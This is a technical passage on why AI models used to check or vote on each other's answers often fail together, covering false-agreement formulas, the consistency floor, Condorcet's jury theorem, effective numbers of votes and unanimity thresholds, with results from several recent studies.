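The covariance of the two errors is that average minus p₁p₂. The error correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 a share p of the time is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study false agreement:

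both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, we should expect both to be wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ of claims. Any overlap beyond that comes from the models' tendency to fail on the same claims. On a yes/no claim, two wrong models must give the same answer, so comparing their answers misses every error they share.

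In the running example, the first model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Suppose the second model also gets 100 wrong. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the claims, or 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.6%, or 46 claims.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Models disagree | Both right | Share of agreed answers that are false |
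|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 | 828 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 108 | 846 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.4, the check gets worse, but disagreements fall from 180 to 108. An engineer who watches only the number of disagreements would see a 40% drop and could easily conclude that the models had improved. Each model's error rate is the same in every row, so testing the models separately would not reveal the problem either.

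In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled 100 excerpts of mathematics tutoring dialogue by what had gone wrong in the student's thinking. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Any two of the models agreed at 0.76 to 0.78, which is conventionally considered substantial, but they agreed with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. The labels require interpretation, and the two human raters agreed with each other less than the models did before they settled their differences. Even so, someone who saw only the models' agreement would have trusted the labels too much.

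### The limits on false agreement

Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is at most the smaller rate and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, when that is above zero. If each model accepts 60% of false claims, at least 20% of false claims will be accepted by both.

If one model is wrong on 10% of claims and another on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of claims when their errors are unrelated. That share can be ten times as high, 5%, if the first model also gets wrong every claim that the second gets wrong.

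The upper limit also gives the share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes:

share exposed = 1 − (false agreement ÷ smaller error rate)

When two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the second model is right on 90% of the questions the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.4, that share falls to 54%. It reaches zero when the weaker model also gets wrong every question that the better model gets wrong.

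When two models have different error rates, checking the better model against the weaker one becomes useless well before the correlation between their errors reaches 1. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the correlation can't exceed 0.69, because the weaker model makes errors that the better one doesn't. At 0.69, the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, so the check exposes none of them. If the two models had equal error rates, the check would still expose some errors at that correlation.

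### When there are more than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the California Court of Appeal decided a case, and one model names the state's Supreme Court while the other names a federal court. A program that compares the answers reports a mismatch. False agreement then has a further factor:

false agreement = rate at which both are wrong × share of those cases in which the wrong answers match

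*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the same split but counts only questions that at least one model gets wrong. If the wrong answers match in 60% of the 46 shared errors, about 28 pass the check undetected and about 18 appear as disagreements. Choosing between the two answers can't correct those 18, because both are wrong.

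When two models are both wrong, how often they choose the same wrong answer varies widely by task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such pairs matched 60% of the time on one set of four-option questions, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The match rate was lower with more options, but it fell by a much smaller proportion than the rate for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a match rate of 87% on multiple-choice legal questions.

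Open-ended tasks leave more ways to be wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared formal descriptions of what a program should do, which models had written from ordinary text. Two wrong descriptions in the same formal language meant the same thing 25% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 10% on another. When they were written in different formal languages, the figures fell to 22% and 6%.

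*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) explains the variation by assuming that each question has one especially tempting wrong answer. A model that errs gives that answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. Two erring models then match with probability s², which is 64% if s is 0.8 and 9% if s is 0.3. The number of possible answers matters less than whether one wrong answer stands out. A mistake in a long calculation can produce almost any number, while a popular misconception leads models to the same wrong answer.

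Two models can choose the same wrong answer with high confidence. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 GPQA science questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 cases across the three pairs. On those shared errors, GPT-4.1 had repeated its answer in about 85% of its samples, and the Claude models in about 78%. The counts are small, but a flag based on self-consistency would probably have missed many of these errors too.

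When two models answer a question separately, their wrong answers may differ, which reveals that at least one is wrong. A verifier loses this protection because it only has to accept the first model's answer, not produce the same one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but often still accepted the old one when asked whether it was correct. If another model gave the outdated answer, comparing it with the answer from a model trained this way would expose the disagreement, but asking that model to verify it would often miss the error.

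### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement in the simplest setting, where two models judge the same fixed claims without seeing each other's verdicts. They used 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: short factual statements, answers to questions that invite misconceptions, yes/no questions about a passage, pairs of texts where one may follow from the other, and film reviews, each with a claim about whether it is favourable. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

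The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. For the text output, they asked whether the claim was true and read the probability of "Yes". For the internal verdict, they trained two kinds of probe on the model's activations. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. Logistic regression is a standard classifier that learns a weight for each activation.

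Their error rates count false claims only, so p₁ is the share of false claims that the first model accepts. A model biased towards "yes" therefore has a high error rate, and so do its partners if they share the bias. At the usual cut-off of 50%, both text outputs in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of that came from the bias towards "yes", so the researchers raised each output's cut-off until it accepted as many claims as the same model's probe did.

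| Verdict | False agreement | Expected from error rates alone | Added by correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output, adjusted | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Mass-mean probe | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 0.28 |

Using probes to read the models' activations, instead of relying on their text outputs, reduced false agreement by about a third, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs. Logistic probes gave a similar result, with 8.8% false agreement compared with 14.5% for text outputs adjusted to match them, although the correlation between errors was 0.12 higher for the probes.

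The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims and the text outputs were not. The gain was also uneven. Mass-mean probes halved false agreement on the misconception questions, made no clear difference on the short factual statements, and did slightly worse than the text outputs on the yes/no questions about passages.

On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors. The models answered with a single word and without written reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the best current systems would be wrong together. The arithmetic linking accuracy, correlation and false agreement still applies to any pair of models.

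### Why choosing another family changed so little

Taking the checker from a different model family made the two models' errors less correlated but changed false agreement little. This choice is often advised on the assumption that the checker will make different mistakes. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, while false agreement was 9.8% and 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

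The formula explains why. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, it becomes

false agreement = 4% + r × 16%

Cutting r, the correlation between the two models' errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Even with r at zero, 4% would remain, and the cut removes only part of the rest. Lowering both models' error rates from 20% to 17.5% would do about as much with no change in correlation. If the paired models from different families each had an error rate of 23% instead of 20%, the gain would disappear.

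In the study, two of the five model families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, which put those pairs at a disadvantage. To remove this disadvantage, Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with just the three larger families.

| Mass-mean probes, three families | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
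| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Expected from error rates alone | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The fairer comparison still gives a gain of only about one percentage point. The gain didn't appear with logistic probes, where both figures were 8.4%, and it was no longer statistically significant in comparisons limited to models of similar size. Figures for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families is little help in predicting whether a particular pair will work.

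This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers help most when they come from a different model family than the solver. In their experiments, the verifier read a whole solution and accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions resembled the solver's. The models in the newer study judged short claims with no reasoning to read. A verifier that is more likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own can fail in an additional way, and using one from a different family may reduce those failures even if it does little about the errors that models make separately.

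### Proving shared errors without an answer key

Everything so far requires answers already marked right or wrong, which a working system usually lacks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without marked answers, that models share some errors. They paired claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72", and had each model judge the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

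The rate at which both models accept both claims in a contradictory pair is a lower bound on false agreement. The researchers call this lower bound the consistency floor. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. A program can count those 6 without an answer key.

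The two-model check cannot catch the other 4. In each, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A flip looks exactly like a right answer because its verdicts are consistent, and they would be correct if the two claims swapped truth values. No amount of unmarked data can therefore raise the floor without a further assumption about which claims are true.

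By the same argument, the rate of false agreement can't exceed the rate at which both models accept the same claim, since in principle every such claim could be false. This upper bound is valid but so loose that it is nearly useless. For text outputs, its typical value ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

The share of false agreements that the floor catches depends on how the models fail. Text outputs at the ordinary cut-off often said "yes" to both claims in a pair, so the floor caught 71% to 98% of their false agreements. With the bias towards "yes" removed, it caught 30% to 78%. For mass-mean probes on the passage questions, it caught only 5%, while 73% of the false agreements were flips by both models. The researchers had trained those probes on both claims of each pair, which pushes a probe towards consistent answers, whether right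 or wrong. A low floor can therefore mean that two models share few errors, or that they share many but make them consistently.

The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on changed facts would be good subjects for this test, since they accept both the old answer and the new one. An invented quotation is harder to catch, because a model that accepts "*Schimmel v. Levin* contains this passage" may well reject "*Schimmel v. Levin* does not contain this passage". If both models do this, there is no contradiction to find. The method also needs pairs of claims that can't both be true. If a program generates two true claims, the method will count two models that rightly accept them as sharing an error.

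The floor also doesn't show which of the other agreed claims are false. To find those, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims both had accepted. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it had trained on and about 0.64 on a new one. For the short factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of its ranking found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had trained on that dataset, but only 38% when it had trained on the others.

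The detector worked as well with activations from one model as with activations from both, so it was picking up each model's own signs of error and nothing specific to the pair. A simple confidence score did nearly as well without using any labeled false agreements. It ranks the agreed claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. With logistic probes, its AUROC was 0.77, and 23% of the claims in its most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

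### A more accurate checker or a more different one

Ideally, a second model would be both accurate and different from the first, but a designer usually has to give up some of one quality to get more of the other. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. The table shows four hypothetical second models for checking the model that gets 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong.

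| Second model | Its error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong | First model's errors exposed | Disagreements to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 10% | 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 108 |
| More accurate | 5% | 0.5 | 38 | 62 | 74 |
| More different | 20% | 0.2 | 44 | 56 | 212 |
| Unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 |

The more accurate checker exposes more errors than the more different one and creates about a third as many disagreements. A checker that is wrong 20% of the time exposes more errors than the accurate one only if the correlation is below about 0.15. With no correlation, this weaker checker exposes 80 of the 100 errors, but 180 of its 260 disagreements are its own mistakes. It may still be worth using when somebody can settle disagreements quickly.

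The more accurate checker is a good check on the first model, but requiring the weaker first model to agree with it prevents few of the checker's own errors. Used alone, the checker would make 50 errors on the 1,000 claims. Requiring agreement removes only 12 of them and leaves 74 claims unsettled.

Measured pairs show the same trade-off. On the short factual statements, the pair of mass-mean probes with the least correlated errors had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the passage questions, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of being different. Picking the most accurate models can also fail, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which most of the strongest models share an error. It proposes adding models one at a time based on how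 much new information each provides about the right answer, which takes both accuracy and difference into account.

Tieman and Markou tested a way to measure how much models differ without using marked answers. They had 38 models reply to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well two models' replies compressed together in one file, adjusting for length and the characters used. Replies with similar structure compress better together. Pairs with less similar replies were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The relation was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, so the measure can help shortlist model pairs but can't replace a test on marked answers.

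Such a test has to be fairly large. If two models are both wrong on 4.6% of claims, a sample of 200 marked claims would contain about nine shared errors on average, but chance could easily make it four or fifteen. A sample that size is enough to spot a very bad pair, but telling apart the two middle choices in the table, with 38 and 44 shared errors per 1,000 claims, would take several thousand marked claims.

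## Voting among several models

When two models disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. A third model can break the tie, or a larger panel can vote. The mathematical case for voting dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries that researchers now apply to panels of language models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers a jury that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that the voters' errors are independent. If both assumptions hold and the voters are equally accurate, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

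Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. A jury of three reaches the right verdict if all three are right, which happens 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, or if exactly two are, which happens 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The total is 78.4%. A jury of nine is right 90% of the time.

If the first premise fails, voting lowers accuracy. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of nine 27%. The premise can also hold on average but fail on particular questions. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when voters share a source of error, a growing panel's accuracy approaches the fraction of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. On the remaining questions, adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely.

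### The effective number of votes

Without independence, a panel carries less information than its size suggests, and a formula from survey statistics measures how much less. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one such score. The average of n independent scores has a variance of v/n. If k scores have an average correlation of r with each other, the variance of their average is (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). Setting the two equal gives

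effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes, and five such judges are equivalent to 1.95. Adding judges can never raise the number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is 2.6 here. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but the majority's accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) assumes that each question has its own chance of a right answer, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1), and that the models vote independently given that chance. On this assumption, if voters are each right 70% of the time with a correlation of 0.391, the majority of three voters is right 72%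 of the time, compared with 78% if they were independent. With nine voters, the figures are 74% and 90%. In the paper's own case, the errors in trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were worth 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy.

### Nine judges worth two votes

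The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. In the main task, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI is similar, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a situation better, and RewardBench asks which of two replies is better. Each set had 1,000 items. For the first three, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

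| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Expected vote accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

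The best single judge tied with the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items as the comparison, which inflates its score somewhat but is unlikely to account for a 6.5-point lead on SNLI. A designer would still need marked answers to find the best judge, which was not the same model on every dataset.

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 90.9% of these verdicts were right. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable than split ones, but far less reliable than they would be with independent judges, who would be right about 99.98% of the time when unanimous. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 29 of these they chose the same wrong label, so checking for disagreement would not have caught the error.

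Some of those errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third of the set on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of labels barely changed the effective number, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some judges also made the panel less accurate, since its accuracy rose in six of the nine cases when Kohli removed one judge.

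Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison favors people in two ways. Kohli had no record of how nine particular people voted, so the human panels are simulated by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, which removes any tendency of individual annotators to share habits across items. The same pool of people also defined the right answer. It is plausible that human panels do better, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

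Panels of smaller models show the same pattern. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-judge juries from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone.

### Five ways of counting the votes

A cleverer counting rule might get more out of the same votes. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, put yes/no questions to five open models, drew 25 samples from each model for every question, and compared five rules:

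- **Majority vote:** the most common answer wins.
- **Highest confidence:** the answer with the highest stated confidence wins.
- **Confidence-weighted vote:** each vote counts in proportion to its stated confidence.
- **Prediction-weighted vote:** each vote counts in proportion to how popular the model expects its answer to be.
- **Surprisingly popular:** the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted wins.

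The last rule is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. For example, a crowd might vote on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg), with each person also predicting how the crowd will vote. Say 80% vote yes and expect 95% of the crowd to do the same. The other 20% know the answer is no, but expect 80% to vote yes. The average prediction is then 92% for "yes" and 8% for "no". Because "no" actually gets 20%, more than predicted, the rule picks "no".

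None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a set of factual yes/no questions, prediction weighting raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 61% to 70% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 74% to 67%. Pooling 125 votes per question from all five models gave no consistent gain either. The models were much better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the correct one, so the rules that rely on predictions or confidence mostly selected the consensus answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted consensus to flag risky questions rather than to choose answers.

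On questions about events after the models' training, every model scored close to 50%, so Condorcet's first premise failed and voting could not have helped. The premise also failed on 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where single samples were right only 10% to 28% of the time. On Com2Sense, a set of commonsense questions, majority voting apparently lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%. This drop is hard to believe, because the models' most common answers hardly changed between two sampling temperatures, and a vote among near-identical samples should score about the same as one sample. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers scored the replies.

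On BoolQ, the fairest of the four tests, majority voting changed the models' accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points, but with 100 questions the margin of error is about nine points either way. The study is good evidence that extra samples don't reliably improve accuracy, but weak evidence that voting reduces it.

A panel has a better chance with numerical estimates, because overestimates can cancel underestimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been as likely to be too high as too low on every question. The thirty answers varied independently around a wrong value, and averaging only brings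 the result closer to that value. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of each model. Yet none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

### The all-wrong rate as a ceiling

A vote can only choose among the answers the models have given. If every model in a pool is wrong on a question, the vote is wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the resulting limit:

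highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-wrong rate

The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. A method that outputs one model's answer can't get these questions right, so its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the all-wrong rate. This limit applies to weighted votes and to routers, which are programs that decide which model should handle each question. It doesn't apply to a system that can write a new answer or withhold one.

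Pairwise correlation isn't enough to determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models. Suppose three models judge the 1,000 yes/no claims of the running example. Each is wrong on 100, and any two are both wrong on 30, for an error correlation of 0.22. The number of claims that all three get wrong could still vary widely.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 90 | 0 |
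| Exactly one wrong | 120 | 210 |
| None wrong | 790 | 760 |
| Ceiling | 100% | 97% |
| Errors left by a majority vote | 90 | 30 |

Both pools are worth 2.1 effective votes, but voting removes only 10 of a single model's 100 errors in Pool 1, compared with 70 in Pool 2. Pool 2 gains more from voting even though its ceiling is lower. The ceiling shows the most that any method could gain, so the gain from voting has to be tested separately.

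Chen measured the all-wrong rate on a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open models.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | All wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% (17 questions) | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% (5 questions) | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

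On MATH-500, always choosing the best of the 67 answers would score 11.2 points higher than the best model. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would be wrong on 2.1% of questions, less than half the observed rate. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of models but got worse as the pool grew. The exact size of the underestimate is uncertain because it is based on 17 questions.

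The format of a question changes how often all the models get it wrong, even when its content stays the same. Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions and had five AI judges grade the free-text replies. In the multiple-choice version, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, all the models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

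Guessing probably explains the 100% ceiling for multiple choice. A model guessing at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so among 52 models, a few will be right by chance on nearly every question. The ceiling therefore includes lucky answers that no method could recognise as right.

Even the part of the ceiling that isn't luck was hard to reach. On an easier mix of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. A trained router closed about 9% of that gap, which could be chance, and two others, which were more elaborate, did worse than the best model alone. Chen also asked GPT-5-mini to pick a model for each question from a description of every model's strengths, and it picked the same top model every time. It is apparently hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

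### Compared with an average model

Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points worse on the easier mix and 10 points worse on a harder set, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But for a designer who doesn't know which model is best, the fairer comparison is with an average member.

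| Test | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, MNLI | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Three small models, four question sets | 45.0% | 52.2% | 55.6% |

The vote beat the average member by 4.5 to 9.7 points in these tests. The second row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the models and less accurate than the other four, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows to use Gemini 3.1 Pro.

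At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers take this to mean that the models collectively know the answer, but some of those right answers must have been guesses. No model correctly answered the remaining five questions, one of which was about a document that the prompt didn't include.

Voting among several models can also beat the best of them when they are about equally good. Chen took six models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5% and compared votes among three different models with votes among three samples from the best model. The three different models did better in all 60 random splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

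### Weighted and learned votes

If some models are better than others, their votes should count for more. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight for a model that is right a share x of the time on questions with K options is

weight = ln((K − 1) × x ÷ (1 − x))

On yes/no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The stronger model outvotes two of the weaker ones (1.69) but loses to three (2.54). A weighted vote is more accurate than any one of its models unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer.

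Computing the weights normally requires answers that have been marked right or wrong. Ai and colleagues also developed versions that instead estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree, and these beat majority voting on three real datasets.

Weighting the judges' votes helps less when their errors are correlated. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their measured accuracy, the panel improved by at most 0.2 points. A method that infers each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. The most stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one whose judges make independent errors.

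Larger gains are possible if a program learns from more than the votes. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to pick among the answers of three small models, using the similarity of the answers and each model's stated confidence, scores for reasoning quality, and past accuracy. It was right on 60.3% of test questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for majority voting. A simpler version of the program scored 5.1 points lower without the similarity measures, so agreement was useful evidence even though counting votes was not the best way to use it.

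The program needed about 3,200 marked questions, all from the same four sets as the test, and would need retraining whenever one of the models changed. Kallem also describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on its figures.

### How many approvals to require

A panel that approves or rejects cases can use a threshold other than a simple majority. Requiring unanimous approval lets fewer bad cases through but rejects more good ones, and accepting a case on a single approval does the opposite. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied this choice using 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception.

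They measured the loss from each rule as

loss = share of good cases rejected + κ × share of bad cases accepted

where κ (kappa) is larger when bad cases are more common or do more damage. They chose a threshold on half the items and tested it on the other half. On a scale where majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, choosing the threshold to suit κ cut the loss to 52.50, even with the false assumption that the models erred independently. Taking the measured correlations into account lowered it to 50.77. The total reduction was 15.7%, and about four-fifths of it came from considering the cost of each kind of error. A designer with little data can therefore get most of the benefit from the costs and each model's error rates.

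Shared errors can also make a unanimous approval weaker evidence that a case is good than a split vote. Suppose five models each approve 80% of good cases, independently. All five share a weakness that makes them approve a tenth of the bad cases, and each approves 20% of the other bad cases, again independently. All five then approve 33% of good cases and 10% of bad ones, so a unanimous approval is about three times as likely for a good case as for a bad one. Exactly four approve 41% of good cases and 0.6% of bad ones, so a four-to-one vote is about 71 times as likely for a good case. The four-to-one vote is stronger evidence because the dissent rules out the shared weakness. This example is extreme, and Kohli's unanimous verdicts were more accurate than the split ones. But Li and Hai show that a split vote can be stronger evidence when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good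 ones.

No threshold removes the shared errors. In Li and Hai's model, each vote depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all the models. If each model is right a share p of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of an endlessly large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Hidden scores of open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. (This is a different measure from the error correlation r, and usually a larger one.) With models that are right 80% of the time, adding voters without end would lower the error rate from 20% to about 14%.

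### Voting to decide when to answer

A system can also use the vote to choose which questions to answer, and withhold or escalate the rest. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares this with answering every question by majority vote, using three runs of the same agent on each question. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points. For three of the four models tested, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, and these models still answered 54% to 62% of the questions.

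Panels of different models show a similar contrast. The table adds Liu's panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 to the nine judges.

| Panel and test | Accuracy, voting on every question | Accuracy when unanimous | Coverage when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, MNLI | 72.0% | 90.9% | 32% |
| Four models, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 85% |
| Four models, MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 48% |
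| Four models, GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 13% |

Accuracy was higher for unanimous answers in every row, but only those on MATH-500 had few enough errors for most uses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test whose questions have up to ten options, nearly a third of the unanimous answers were wrong.

In Liu's account of matching wrong answers, the rate of unanimous errors is the rate at which all models are wrong times sᴹ, where M is the number of models and s is again the chance that an erring model gives the tempting answer. If all four models are wrong on 5% of questions, they make unanimous errors on 2% of questions when s is 0.8, but only 0.04% when s is 0.3. Adding models therefore makes unanimity much safer if wrong answers vary, but only a little safer if models tend to make the same mistake.

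The models have to vote before they see each other's answers. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested agents on medical questions before and after they consulted each other. With Qwen3-32B, consultation raised the share of unanimous votes from 68% to 94%, but it also raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer from 15% to 27%. The AUROC of agreement as a sign of a correct answer fell from 0.65 to 0.53, close to chance.

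How long models take to agree can still indicate how reliable their answer is. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which also used medical questions, 13.4% of answers were wrong when the agents agreed immediately, compared with 58.2% when they took until the fourth round. A system that records only the final agreement would treat these two cases alike.

### Why checkable answers help

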